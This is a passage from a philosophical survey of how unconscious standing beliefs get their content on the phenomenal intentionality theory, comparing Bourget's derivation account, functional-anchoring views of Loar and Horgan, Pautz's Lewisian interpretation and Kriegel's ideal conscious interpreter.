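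His 2010 paper contains a thought experiment about where the rest of the content might come from. Bob has been blind from birth and has never experienced colour, even in imagination. A cosmic accident inverts the colours of all objects and puts Bob to sleep for several weeks. While he sleeps, an international convention inverts the meanings of the colour words, so that people can once again truthfully call ripe bananas "yellow". Years later, Bob still does not know about either change. He argues with Alice, who can see, about the colour of his mother's dining room walls, which were pale green before the accident and are pink now. Bob says they are "pink", and Alice says they are "pale green", which is now the correct word for their colour. Alice seems to be right and Bob wrong.

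Suppose that a sighted man, Chris, also slept through the change and has not noticed it since, because he has been wearing contact lenses that make everything look black and white. He too calls the walls "pink". We would expect Chris and Alice to be thinking of the same colour but using different words for it. Chris can imagine pink, and this fixes what he is thinking about. Bob can think of pink only as the colour with a certain name, or as the colour of certain objects, so what he is thinking about changes when the name or the objects change. Bourget concludes that Bob's thoughts about colour get their content through deference, matching or both.

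The sleeper's belief gets its content from the thought she is disposed to have, that monkeys like bananas. When she has this thought, she might experience some words and a hazy image of a long-tailed animal climbing a tree, which could equally be a lemur. If her thought is still about monkeys, that may be because monkeys fit a description she associates with the word "monkey", or because she uses the word as zoologists do. The description would consist of things she can experience, such as shapes, movements and perhaps causal relations. Unlike Hume, Bourget does not require these to be simple sensations. He thinks people can also experience causation, the passage of time and the persistence of objects.

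So the account relies less on the subject's own experiences than the simple dispositional picture suggests. When Bob is asleep and believes that ripe bananas are yellow, his belief derives from a thought of his own, but that thought may derive from other people's colour experiences. Any states of his own that the thought derives from differ from it in content. To this extent, Bourget gives up the idea that a belief always inherits its content from a matching experience in the same person.

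Large numbers are more difficult. Bob can defer to people who see colours, but nobody seems able to experience 1.412 × 10¹⁸ as such, so the rest of us have nobody to defer to. Bourget suggests that people grasp symbols and rules that allow them to imitate thinkers who grasp facts about such numbers. In 2010 he also allowed that some contents might depend on inferential connections between states. Either proposal could be right, but much of the content would then come from rules and inferences, and he has not shown in detail how experience and these other factors together pick out one number. The qualification "at least partly" keeps his view consistent with the phenomenal intentionality theory, but it also allows experience to contribute very little.

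The first link in the chain raises a different question, because the sleeper may die before she wakes and so never have the thought from which her belief is supposed to get its content. Bourget's definition is in terms of relations to other intentional states, and a disposition is at best a relation to a kind of thought, which may have no instances. He needs to count this as the right sort of relation, as his later definition with Mendelovici does by allowing derivation from merely possible states. But he is in a better position than Searle, because he does not claim that the belief has the same kind of intentionality as the thought, and so does not have to explain how a mere disposition could have it.

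### The "split second" argument

The originality thesis requires a separate argument. Bourget considers his experience of the whiteness of his computer screen. It seems to him that a being could pop into existence, have this experience for a split second and disappear, without ever being in any other intentional state. If that is possible, the experience does not need the support of other intentional states, so it is underived. He thinks the same holds for all other experiences.

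He also offers evidence for readers who distrust such intuitions. Human brains resemble those of other species more closely in their perceptual systems than in their cognitive ones, so there are probably animals with sensory experiences like ours and almost none of our thoughts. People can also have one kind of experience without another. Some see but do not hear, some see shapes but not colours, and some with brain damage recognise movement but cannot tell shapes apart.

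Allen-Hermanson (2018), in *Representation, Consciousness, and Time*, objects that the thought experiment relies on an ambiguity in "split second" and that the empirical argument begs the question. William James's distinction between two senses of "the present", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness*, shows how the phrase could be ambiguous. The strict present has no duration, while the present as people experience it lasts long enough to include some change. If the imaginary being exists only for a durationless instant, it is not obvious that it has an experience at all. If it exists for a short time, its experience has earlier and later phases, which may depend on one another. The reader would then have imagined a brief stretch of consciousness rather than one experience in complete isolation.

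The empirical argument also has a gap. The clinical cases show at most that people can lack this or that kind of experience while having others. Even if a person can lack any particular kind, it does not follow that she can have a single experience and no others, and none of the patients is in that state. Bourget concedes that no amount of such data could demonstrate the possibility he needs, but he thinks the data support it.

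The account of standing belief does not need the split-second argument. The sleeper's belief is derived because of its relation to her thoughts, and this would still be true if experiences depended on one another. But if every experience depended on other experiences, none would be underived, which would be a problem for Bourget's theory of consciousness. His argument for the strong derivation thesis would also need repair, because he could no longer say that every chain ends in an underived state. He could say instead that every chain leads to a stream of experiences that depend only on each other, which would be enough to support the claim that the sleeper's belief gets its content from consciousness.

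It would be much worse for the account if experiences depended on beliefs. The sleeper's belief would get its content from a thought, the thought from experiences, and the experiences from beliefs again. Against this, Bourget points out that familiar illusions persist even when people know about them, which suggests that what people experience is largely independent of what they believe. He also imagines a creature that comes into existence by accident and survives just long enough to have a few experiences. Perhaps its life is too short for it to have any beliefs, but most people would not rule out its having experiences for that reason. The illusions show only that an experience can persist despite a belief that contradicts it, not that it could occur in a mind with no beliefs. The short-lived creature better supports the claim Bourget needs, and it does not have to be limited to a single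 experience or a split second.

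## Content fixed by functional connections or by the best rational fit

On Bourget's account, the sleeper's belief gets its content from a particular thought she is disposed to have when awake. But her belief is connected to much else in her mind. For example, she would expect a monkey to take a banana from her hand, and she would be surprised if it threw the banana back. Some defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory hold that a standing belief gets its content from its place in a whole conscious mind rather than from one disposition.

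Brian Loar, and Terence Horgan with John Tienson and George Graham, develop this idea by appealing to the belief's causal connections with conscious states. Adam Pautz instead asks which beliefs would make the most rational sense of everything the person has experienced and is disposed to do.

### Anchoring a network in experience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loar, Horgan, Tienson and Graham think that states without experience get their content from functional relations to states that have content through their phenomenal character. A state's functional relations are, roughly, what usually causes it and what it usually causes. For example, things the sleeper saw and heard caused her belief about monkeys, and that belief, together with a wish to please a monkey, would cause her to go out and buy fruit. Many of the states the belief interacts with are also standing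 beliefs, which get their content from their own connections. The content of this network ultimately depends on experiences, which do not get their content from the standing beliefs.

These philosophers disagree about how much the anchor includes. Loar attributes phenomenal intentionality only to perceptual and other sensory states. On his view, much of a thought's content comes from what he calls "lateral connections" to other mental states, which lead eventually to sensory ones. Horgan and Tienson (2002) include conscious thoughts in the anchor. They claim that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different both from wondering whether they do and from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets".

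To show how much experience settles, Horgan and Tienson imagine a *phenomenal duplicate* of the reader, which has exactly the reader's experiences throughout its existence but may be only a brain in a vat. When the reader sees a picture hanging crooked, the duplicate has an experience that is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of it. It also has the feeling of accepting what it seems to see, so Horgan and Tienson credit it with beliefs about those things. It can also believe that a picture behind it is crooked, and can test this by seeming to turn round and look. They think it even shares the reader's scientific beliefs, because the same web of belief links these to the same possible tests.

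They add that a thought's phenomenal character settles what the thought is about only if the thinker has "a sufficiently rich network of actual and possible phenomenal/intentional states". So even the conscious thoughts in the anchor depend on other states for their content.

This argument concerns conscious states, so it does not show that the sleeper's belief has content while she sleeps. Horgan and Tienson may not think that it has content then, strictly speaking. In a note, they call a view of Laird Addis's at least very close to the truth. Addis holds that only conscious states are literally intentional, and that beliefs nobody is thinking count as mental because of their relation to consciousness. His view is closer to eliminativism than to derivativism, which may help explain why Horgan and Tienson are so hard to classify.

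### Why functional role needs the anchor

Many philosophers have tried to explain content by functional role alone. As Mendelovici and Bourget describe this approach, an internal representation gets its content from its causal relations to other representations, sensory stimulation and bodily movements. Usually only relations that correspond to correct inferences count.

Defenders of the anchor object that it is unclear why a state with a certain role should represent anything at all. Graham, Horgan and Tienson, and later Horgan and Graham, use the argument about undetached rabbit parts to add that functional role does not settle a thought's content, so its phenomenal character must. Loar instead wants a kind of content that does not depend on the thinker's surroundings but still helps to determine what she refers to in them. He argues that causal relations inside the head cannot supply such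 content but experiences can, because they purport to be of something whether or not it exists.

A purely sensory anchor probably does not solve the problem about rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts, and they look the same. If functional role is compatible with both contents, adding experiences that fit both equally well does not obviously help.

Horgan and his colleagues avoid this difficulty by holding that thoughts have their own phenomenal character, but they face another. The sleeper's belief is connected to conscious thoughts about monkeys, bananas, zoos and fruit shops, and they must explain why its content is that monkeys like bananas and not, say, that zoos buy bananas. If the belief has this content because it is disposed to cause the thought that monkeys like bananas, the view is much the same as Searle's or Bourget's. If the whole pattern of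 connections determines the content, then functional role determines content, which these philosophers said it could not do. They can reply that functional role may be able to match a belief with one of the many contents that conscious thoughts already have, even if it could not have produced those contents. This reply is plausible, but it makes the account depend heavily on the phenomenal character of thought.

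### Pautz's stages

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, starts from David Lewis's 1974 question of how the non-intentional facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and wants. Lewis answered, roughly, that Karl has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of him assigns. An interpretation here is just an assignment of beliefs and desires, and nobody has to make it. Pautz keeps this answer for Karl's simpler beliefs, but requires the interpretation to fit Karl's conscious experiences. Kriegel appeals to a possible conscious interpreter, whereas Pautz appeals to Karl's own experiences.

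Pautz's account begins with sensory experience. When Karl sees a tomato, he is conscious of something reddish and round. Pautz holds that Karl's brain alone determines this experience, so a brain in a void with the same activity would have the same experience. He thinks the contents of experience are thin, in that they include colours, shapes and movements but not being a tomato or being edible. Karl also experiences himself as making things happen, which lets Pautz distinguish Karl's actions from his other bodily movements without mentioning beliefs or desires.

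Karl's experiences then give him reasons for beliefs and desires. Seeing something red and round gives him a reason to believe that something red and round is there, and severe pain gives him a reason to want it to stop. His experiences also give him reasons for beliefs that go a little beyond them. If all the emeralds he has seen were green, he has a reason to believe that all emeralds are green.

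The best interpretation is the one that makes Karl most rational overall, given his history of experiences and the resulting dispositions to act. His beliefs should respond to the reasons his experiences give him, and his beliefs, desires and actions should make sense together. If several interpretations tie for best, the only beliefs he definitely has are those they all assign him.

So far these beliefs have only narrow content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of earlier papers by Pautz, causal relations to the environment then fix the beliefs' wide content. Suppose a distant planet has animals that look and behave just like monkeys but belong to a different species. A sleeper there could have a belief with the same narrow content as our sleeper's, but it would be about those animals.

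Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reads Lewis's theory differently. He takes Lewis to hold that the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. Pautz needs a test of rationality instead, because he thinks nearly all the beliefs of the brain in the void are false. An interpretation that made them true would probably be wrong.

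### Karl and the rock

Suppose Karl has no language. He sees a rock flying towards his head and steps out of the way. Pautz compares two interpretations of what Karl does:

| | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the rock | It is coming towards his head | It is moving away from him |
| Desire | Not to be hit | To be hit on the head |
| Belief about stepping aside | It will get him out of the way | It will magically make the rock turn back and hit him |

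On either interpretation, stepping aside is a sensible way for Karl to get what he wants, so his behaviour does not decide between them, but his experience does. He sees the rock coming towards him, which gives him a reason to believe that it is. On the perverse interpretation, he ignores this reason, wants something he has no reason to want, and believes in a magical effect that presumably nothing in his past supports. The sensible interpretation involves none of this irrationality, so it gives Karl's actual beliefs and desires.

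The same kind of comparison works for the sleeper. Suppose she is disposed to bring bananas whenever she visits monkeys. Perhaps she believes that monkeys like bananas and wants to please them, or she believes that they hate bananas and wants to annoy them. If she has often watched monkeys grab and eat bananas, the first interpretation is better. Her past experiences and present dispositions make it better even while she is in dreamless sleep. Pautz's account therefore does not have to derive her belief's content from a future thought she may never have.

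Pautz argues against Fodor's view that beliefs are stored inner sentences. In his example, Karl is starving and eats vanilla ice cream for five minutes. For ten seconds, a fault in his brain replaces his inner sentences with ones meaning that the ice cream tastes disgusting and that he will have this disgusting stuff in his mouth. His experiences and behaviour do not change. Fodor's view seems to imply that for those ten seconds Karl believes the ice cream is disgusting and wants it for that reason. Pautz finds this absurd. He assigns beliefs to Karl as a whole, so a change in inner sentences that affects neither Karl's experiences nor his dispositions does not change what Karl believes. A follower of Fodor could reply that new sentences that kept causing the same behaviour would still mean what the old ones meant, but that would make their content depend less on their causal history.

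### Rival contents and the role of language

Sometimes no interpretation is best. Pautz imagines that a mechanism in Karl's brain makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. Karl might believe that there are 167 shells and want to wave at 167, or he might mistakenly believe that there are 168 and want to wave at 168. People cannot see the difference between 167 shells and 168, so his experience does not favor either interpretation. Pautz concludes that Karl has no belief about the exact number. But if Karl keeps laying out three shells to make necklaces, his experience does give him a reason to believe that there are three. Pautz counts it as a strength of his account that it explains why creatures without language cannot have beliefs about large exact numbers.

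People with language can have such beliefs, and Pautz explains them differently. A person can believe something by understanding and accepting a sentence that means it. The earliest words got their meanings from beliefs that people could have without language, and later words got theirs from idealised rules for their use. The sleeper's belief is probably simple enough to have without language, but believing that garden snails are hermaphrodites probably requires it.

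Other rival contents fit all of a person's experiences. Let "grue" describe things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald Karl has seen is both green and grue. But his experiences give him a better reason to believe all emeralds are green, because green is the simpler, or more "natural", property. Similarly, Pautz says that Karl's use of "plus" in arithmetic also fits a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for him to compute, but the rule for addition is more natural.

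Horgan and Graham object that this makes it a brute fact that naturalness helps to determine content. Pautz replies that everyone already accepts that addition is more natural than its deviant rival, and that his opponents need a brute law of their own, linking a state of Karl's brain to the experience of thinking about addition. His reply works better for beliefs without language than for words. Naturalness matters in the emerald case because it affects what Karl has reason to believe. But Pautz describes naturalness as an external constraint on the meaning of the word "plus", and one function's being more natural does not by itself explain why people mean that one.

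Undetached rabbit parts are a harder case for Pautz than grue. Future emeralds could turn out to be green and not grue, but rabbits and undetached rabbit parts never occur without each other. Any experience that gives Karl a reason to believe there is a rabbit also seems to give him a reason to believe there are undetached rabbit parts. Pautz can say that the belief about rabbits is simpler, or that a belief's content is sometimes indeterminate, which he already says about beliefs involving democracy.

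### Irrational beliefs

Pautz argues that an account based on the most rational interpretation can still allow irrational beliefs, because the best interpretation minimises irrationality but need not eliminate it. If mental illness regularly puts Karl's behaviour at odds with his experiences, the best interpretation will include beliefs that go against his evidence. Language allows for more extreme cases. Someone with Cotard's syndrome may claim to be dead, and Pautz thinks she can believe this by accepting the sentence "I'm dead" and understanding it in at least a minimal sense.

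This account depends heavily on the notion of acceptance. Pautz cannot define accepting a sentence as believing what it means, since he uses acceptance to explain such beliefs. He says acceptance often involves a disposition to use the sentence in reasoning and planning, but admits he has no general analysis of it.

For creatures without language, the account may also explain away real irrational beliefs. Suppose Karl, who has no language, avoids a cave where nothing bad has ever happened to him. He may irrationally believe that it is dangerous, or he may just dislike the damp. The second interpretation makes him more rational, so it is the correct one on this account, other things being equal. Pautz could look for further evidence, such as whether Karl feels afraid near the cave or brings a spear. If none of this favours the first interpretation, Pautz has to deny that Karl secretly believes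 the cave is dangerous. This is a problem only for people who think there must be a further fact about what Karl believes.

Irrationality is less of a problem for Horgan and his colleagues, because on their view the phenomenal character of a conscious thought fixes its content even if the thinker reasons badly. But there may be a limit to how badly she can reason and still have the thought. The philosopher Schwarz considers a woman who meets none of the usual conditions of rationality but supposedly thinks that her husband has been abducted. He grants that she may have a certain feeling when the corresponding sentence occurs in her mind, but does not see how she could have the concept of her husband or of abduction. If he is right, Pautz's account correctly implies that she lacks the belief, and Horgan and Tienson need their condition about a rich network to get the same result.

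### How much phenomenology the account needs

Lewis's theory does not have to start from consciousness. J. Robert G. Williams combines it with a tracking theory. On that theory, Karl has evidence of a tomato because a state of his brain has the biological function of tracking round, red things. So although the comparison about the rock succeeds, it does not by itself support the phenomenal intentionality theory. Pautz also has to show that conscious experience supplies Karl's evidence and that tracking does not explain experience.

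Pautz argues for this with the example of a child whose parents come from different planets. In the father's population, a certain brain state has the function of tracking blue, and in the mother's, the same state has the function of tracking yellow. The child has no eyes, but this state gives him a colour hallucination. The biological functions do not settle whether he experiences blue or yellow, but Pautz thinks it makes no sense for this to be indeterminate. A defender of tracking could choose a more specific relation that favours one colour, but Pautz objects that any such choice would be arbitrary.

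Pautz's account relies on sensory phenomenology, but he argues that thoughts have no phenomenal character of their own. If thoughts were separate experiences, Karl could see the rock coming, fear it and duck while secretly judging that there was only a stationary giant cube in front of him. Kriegel accepts that such cases are possible. Horgan and Tienson can rule them out, because they require thoughts to be connected with other states, but Pautz objects that they do not explain why these experiences need such connections when experiences of colour do not. He adds that they need many brute laws linking brain states to particular thoughts. His own account also includes brute connections, between brain states and sensory experiences, so his advantage is only that he needs fewer.

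Horgan has replied that a being could have all of Karl's sensory experiences and dispositions and still understand nothing, because it would only be manipulating symbols. Pautz asks where understanding would be missing. It seems clear that a being who sees three shells and strings them into a necklace as Karl does can think that there are three shells. Karl might next learn to count by pointing to parts of his body, with his big toe standing for 29, and later learn numerals and a word for addition. Pautz finds no step at which Karl would need a new kind of experience. This does not prove that there is no such step, but Horgan should say where it would come.

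## Kriegel's ideal conscious interpreter

On Pautz's view, the best interpretation of a person settles what she believes, even if nobody produces that interpretation. Kriegel thinks that the content of the sleeper's belief has to come from someone's conscious thought, though not necessarily her own. It comes from the thought that an ideal observer would have on working out what she believes.

Kriegel held the general thesis behind this view several years before he developed the view itself. Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, asks how anyone can represent Bigfoot, since representing something seems to be a relation to it and nobody can stand in a relation to what does not exist. He answers that consciously representing Bigfoot is a way of being conscious, roughly as waltzing is a way of dancing, and not a relation to anything. Representing Bigfoot unconsciously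 does involve a relation, but only to conscious representations of Bigfoot. This leaves open what the relation is, and in 2011 Kriegel proposed that it is interpretation, both in his book *The Sources of Intentionality* and in "Cognitive Phenomenology as the Basis of Unconscious Content", his chapter in Bayne and Montague's *Cognitive Phenomenology*.

*The Sources of Intentionality* contains two rival accounts of how conscious states get their content. One explains content in terms of ways of being conscious, and the other is a tracking theory that involves higher-order states, which represent other mental states. Orlando (2012), who reviewed the book, thinks Kriegel mildly prefers the tracking theory. She also notes that he combines both with the same interpretivist account of derived content, so we can assess what he says about the sleeper without choosing between them.

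### The definition

According to Kriegel, a state without phenomenal character has content C if and only if an ideal interpreter is disposed to ascribe C to it. An ideal interpreter is a possible conscious being who is perfectly rational and knows all the facts except those about derived content.

The interpreter therefore knows how the sleeper's brain is organised, what has happened to her, and what she would do in any situation. The interpreter also knows what her experiences are about, because their content is not derived. Kriegel thinks that conscious thoughts can have underived content too, so if she once stood in front of a cage and consciously thought that monkeys like bananas, the interpreter knows this. But the interpreter does not start out knowing what her standing belief is about or what her words mean, because the content of both is derived.

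These facts have to be left out because the account would otherwise be circular. If the interpreter could look up the content of the sleeper's belief, the ascription would be correct because the belief already had that content, so the ascription could not explain why the belief has it.

In a passage that Vitasovic quotes from the chapter, Kriegel describes the same arrangement in terms of the unconscious state. The state must have "the disposition to elicit the right interpretation in the right interpreter", but it need not manifest that disposition. Kriegel calls the content of such a state a *response-dependent* property. Some philosophers think that colours are like this. On their view, a banana is yellow because it is disposed to look yellow to normal observers in daylight, so it stays yellow in a dark cupboard. Similarly, the sleeper's belief would be about monkeys all night even though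 nobody was interpreting her.

### The regress in Dennett's account

Kriegel takes the idea of interpretation from Daniel Dennett. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing a chess computer might expect it to move its queen because it "wants" to keep the queen and "believes" a bishop is threatening it. Dennett thinks that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way.

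Suppose the zookeeper takes the intentional stance towards the sleeper and concludes that she believes monkeys like bananas. His conclusion also has content, since it is about her and about monkeys. If all content comes from interpretation, his conclusion has this content only because a second interpreter ascribes it to him. The second interpreter's ascription then requires a third interpreter, and so on, so no interpreter in the series has content independently of the next.

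According to Vitasovic, Dennett responds by dividing an intelligent system into less intelligent subsystems, and dividing those again, until only neurons are left. The regress then ends in things with no intentionality of their own. Kriegel describes Dennett as holding that all intentional states derive their content from each other and none has underived content. Dividing the system up may well explain how something intelligent can be made of unintelligent parts, but it does not obviously explain why the zookeeper's conclusion is about monkeys, which is what the regress calls into question.

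Kriegel stops the regress by requiring the interpreter to be conscious. The ideal interpreter consciously thinks that the sleeper believes monkeys like bananas. That thought gets its content from its own phenomenal character, so no second interpreter is needed.

But we could also avoid the regress by saying that the sleeper believes monkeys like bananas because the assignment of beliefs that best predicts her behaviour includes this one, whether or not anybody ever makes that assignment. Lewis and Pautz both understand interpretations this way. Ball (2022), in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, asks what role, if any, the interpreter has in interpretationist theories, and the question is particularly awkward for Kriegel. The regress shows that if content comes from acts of interpretation, some of these acts must have content of their own, but it doesn't show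 that content does come from such acts.

The ideal interpreter's knowledge might also restart the regress, although no critic seems to have published this objection. At any moment, people are not thinking about most of what they know. If the interpreter's knowledge of the sleeper's brain were like this, it would consist of standing states, which would need another interpreter to give them content. Kriegel could reply that the ideal interpreter has all the relevant facts consciously in mind at once. This reply is consistent, but no human interpreter comes close to doing this, and it is not obvious that any possible being could.

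### Cognitive phenomenology in the interpreter

Sensory experience alone does not seem to give the interpreter's thought the right content. A mental image of a woman, a monkey and a banana would fit the thought that the woman believes monkeys like bananas just as well as the thought that she hopes they do, or that she once saw a monkey eating one. If phenomenal character has to determine which of these the interpreter is thinking, thinking must have a phenomenal character beyond that of mental images, feelings and inner speech.

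Philosophers call this *cognitive phenomenology*. Mendelovici and Bourget's (2013) *Review of Tim Bayne and Michelle Montague's Cognitive Phenomenology* gives an example from Charles Siewert's chapter. A friend asks Siewert whether he brought the book. For a moment he has no idea which book she means, and then he suddenly realises. Siewert thinks that this realisation has a non-sensory felt character. Kriegel's chapter assumes that experiences of this general kind exist and uses them in a new way, to explain unconscious intentionality. According to a passage that Vitasovic quotes, unconscious intentionality ultimately rests on "the cognitive phenomenology of conscious interpretation".

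Several other contributors to the collection deny that cognitive phenomenology exists. Mendelovici and Bourget report that Jesse Prinz, and Michael Tye and Briggs Wright, explain examples like Siewert's as cases of imagery, inner speech or emotion. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet argue that thought has no phenomenology of its own because it does not give rise to an explanatory gap, the apparent impossibility of explaining in physical terms why a state feels as it does. Elsewhere Kriegel argues that thought does give rise to this gap, and so has its own phenomenology. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect that the two sides may partly disagree about where sensory phenomenology ends.

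Even if the sceptics are right about human beings, Kriegel's definition could still hold, because the ideal interpreter is only a possible being and might have experiences that humans lack. But the main evidence that such experiences are possible comes from people who claim to have them. The interpreter would also have less evidence. If the sleeper's conscious thoughts about monkeys had no cognitive phenomenology, most of their content would probably be derived too, and the interpreter would have to work it out from her sensory experiences and behaviour.

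### Comparison with the other accounts

In the chapter, Kriegel argues that interpretivism is a better account of unconscious content than potentialism, inferentialism or eliminativism. *Potentialism* is his name for Searle's account. He uses *inferentialism* for the view that unconscious states get their content from inferential connections to conscious ones, and he finds this view in Loar and in Horgan and Graham.

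Interpretivism covers more states than potentialism does. In his later survey, Kriegel cites Martin Davies's example of the 2.5D sketch. This sketch, a stage that David Marr posited in early vision, represents the orientation and distance of visible surfaces. Davies notes that it is not even potentially conscious in any intuitive sense. Searle therefore has to deny that it is an intentional state, whereas an ideal interpreter can ascribe content to it even if it never becomes conscious.

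The sketch is not a problem for inferentialism, because it belongs to a system that also includes conscious states. To show how inferentialism assigns a particular content, Kriegel describes an unconscious belief that p which interacts with a conscious belief that if p then q to produce a conscious belief that q. For instance, the sleeper might later think that if monkeys like bananas, bananas would make a good present for the sanctuary, and conclude that they would make a good present. Inferentialism then assigns the content that monkeys like bananas to the unconscious state that took her from one thought to the other. But an unconscious belief that monkeys like bananas and grapes would have led her to the same conclusion. To rule out that content, the inferentialist has to look at her other inferences, which is much the same as what the interpreter does.

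Kriegel emphasises that interpretivism treats mental and non-mental content alike. On his view, a sentence, a painting and an unconscious belief all have the content that the best conscious interpretation would assign them. Searle and the inferentialists need a second account for sentences and paintings, because these are not potentially conscious and do not take part in anyone's inferences as beliefs do. They could adopt, for example, Paul Grice's view that words get their meaning from what speakers intend to communicate.

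This advantage is smaller than it looks. An ideal interpreter would presumably interpret a sentence by considering what speakers intended by it, and the sleeper's belief by considering what she was disposed to think. The interpreter would then be using the facts that Grice and Searle appeal to as evidence, and those facts still differ from case to case. So Kriegel probably lacks a single explanation of why the interpreter ascribes these contents, even though he has a single formula for all of them.

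Kriegel's account has a simpler advantage over eliminativism, in that it agrees with what people say about the sleeper's beliefs and what scientists say about her visual system. This is a reason to prefer his account only if the interpreter can give these states content.

### The interpreter and the sleeper

Applied to the sleeper, the procedure has five steps:

1. The interpreter considers her brain, her history, and everything she is disposed to do. This includes what she would consciously think, and what sounds she would make, if someone woke her and asked about monkeys.
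2. The interpreter also considers the contents of her past experiences and conscious thoughts. She has seen monkeys grab bananas, and has sometimes thought that they like them.
3. The interpreter compares the beliefs and desires that might explain all this. If she believed that monkeys hate bananas, her assent on waking and her habit of bringing bananas to the sanctuary would be hard to explain. If she believed only that zoos buy bananas, this would not explain why she expects a monkey to take one from her hand.
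4. The interpreter consciously concludes that she believes monkeys like bananas. This thought has its content through its own phenomenal character.
5. Because an ideal interpreter is disposed to reach this conclusion, her belief has the content that monkeys like bananas.

The first four steps describe what an ideal interpreter would do, and on Kriegel's view nobody has to carry them out. It also makes no difference if the sleeper dies before she wakes, since the interpreter can consider what she would have thought.

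Kriegel writes that the best interpretation assigns the belief to the system whose state it is. So the interpreter considers the sleeper as a whole rather than a part of her brain in isolation. This helps with beliefs that may not correspond to a distinct part of the brain, such as Kriegel's example of an unconscious belief that 13.46 is greater than 8.27. Few people have ever thought about this pair of numbers, but an interpreter could ascribe the belief to anyone who understands decimals.

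### Does interpretation make the content or detect it?

Suppose the ideal interpreter is right that the sleeper believes monkeys like bananas. If the interpreter is right because the sleeper already has that belief, the interpreter merely detects its content, and Kriegel still has to explain where that content came from. If the sleeper has the belief because the interpreter would ascribe it, it is unclear what the interpreter could get right or wrong, and an ascription with no independent fact to match seems arbitrary.

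Nobody appears to have published this dilemma as an objection to Kriegel, but it applies to interpretivism in general. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne attributes to Dennett and Donald Davidson the conjecture that it is an a priori truth that there is no gap between our best judgements about what someone believes and what she does believe. This conjecture does not resolve the dilemma, because there would be no gap whether the interpreter detected beliefs perfectly or the interpreter's verdict made the belief what it is.

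Kriegel has to say that the interpreter's verdict gives the standing belief its content, as his talk of response-dependence implies. He can then avoid arbitrariness by saying that the interpreter responds to something other than that content. Observers of a yellow surface respond to how it reflects light, and on a response-dependent view the surface counts as yellow because of their response. The ideal interpreter likewise responds to facts about the sleeper's brain, dispositions and experiences. These facts can support one ascription better than another, even though none of them is yet a fact about what her standing belief is about.

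This seems to answer the dilemma as stated, but it makes the interpreter seem unnecessary. If the facts about the sleeper and the standards of rationality already determine which ascription is best, we could say that they determine her belief's content without an interpreter. Kriegel might reply that facts and standards cannot have the content "monkeys like bananas", and that only a conscious thought can introduce it. But the sleeper has had conscious thoughts with this content, and the interpreter knows about them. At least in her case, it would be simpler to derive her belief's content from her own thoughts than from a possible stranger's.

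Vitasovic reports Pitt's related objection that interpreting a state does not change its intrinsic nature. She agrees, and adds that it makes no causal difference to the state. On her reading, Kriegel's unconscious states have only "as-if" intentionality. She argues that we do not accept as-if experiences, since she either experiences the bitterness of her coffee or doesn't, and that we therefore should not accept as-if contents either.

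The comparison with bitterness begs the question against Kriegel, much as her definition of "genuinely intentional" did against the moderate thesis. Written words seem to have derived meaning, whereas nothing has derived bitterness. Kriegel also thinks that non-phenomenal intentionality sometimes depends on things outside the subject, and that phenomenal intentionality never does.

The point about causation is harder for Kriegel to answer, as it was for Searle. What an interpreter would think has no effect on the sleeper, so it is unclear how her belief's content could help explain why she buys bananas. Kriegel can reply that the explanation is still good because it identifies the brain structure that moves her, and the facts that make the structure move her as it does also lead the interpreter to ascribe the content. On this reply, the content helps us understand what she does but does not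 cause anything.

Kriegel also accepts a difference between conscious and unconscious representation that bears on whether the content of the sleeper's belief is her own. A conscious state represents something *to* its subject. He writes that an unconscious state in the visual system can represent a circle "to a neuroscientist", but only because the neuroscientist has a separate representation of that state. In the same way, the sleeper's belief would presumably represent something about monkeys to the ideal interpreter, not to the sleeper.

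### Rival interpretations

Pitt also objects that a state may have many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, and so would have just as many contents. How serious this objection is depends on how we read Kriegel's definition. In one passage that Vitasovic quotes, Kriegel requires only that "some possible ideal interpreter" interpret the state under some conditions. Suppose two interpretations of a state are equally good, and one possible ideal interpreter would choose the first and another the second. If one interpreter's verdict is enough, the state has both contents.

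Kriegel can avoid this by requiring all ideal interpreters to agree. When the evidence supports two interpretations equally, a perfectly rational interpreter would presumably choose neither, so the state would have neither content. Vitasovic reads him in roughly this way. But some states may then have no definite content. Kriegel expects such cases to be "extremely infrequent, and to that extent harmless", because there is normally a best interpretation and an ideal interpreter would recognise it.

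Vitasovic replies that even rare indeterminacy is too much, because defenders of the theory say that phenomenal character matters partly because it makes content determinate. This objection seems too strict. The defenders claim that phenomenal states have determinate content in themselves, and it does not follow that every state deriving its content from them is equally determinate. An actual interpreter's thought about an obscure poem could be determinate while the poem remained ambiguous.

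Kriegel's expectation that ties will be rare is more doubtful, though it is reasonable for the sleeper's belief. Everything she does at the sanctuary fits both a belief about monkeys and a belief about undetached monkey parts. But if her conscious thoughts have cognitive phenomenology, then on Kriegel's view they are definitely about monkeys. The interpreter knows this and can use it to interpret the standing belief that produces them.

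For an early visual state, the interpreter may have no conscious thought to use in this way. In his survey, Kriegel repeats Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection cannot favor tracking one of two properties that always occur together over tracking the other, since both are equally useful to track. He also describes the argument that no tracking relation can distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. If these arguments are good, facts about what a visual state tracks and what it evolved to do will often leave the ideal interpreter with several equally good candidates for its content. Kriegel could say that the interpreter should prefer simpler contents, as Pautz does, or that such states have fairly coarse contents. But he cannot easily combine these arguments with the claim that ties are extremely rare.

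### A being that need not exist

The ideal interpreter probably does not exist, so it seems strange that the sleeper's actual belief could get its content from a thought nobody ever has. No critic appears to have published this as a separate objection to Kriegel, although Vitasovic objects more generally to his reliance on dispositions.

Kriegel can answer, as Searle did with his example of poison, that the disposition itself exists. The sleeper's brain actually has the organisation and history that would lead an ideal interpreter to a certain conclusion.

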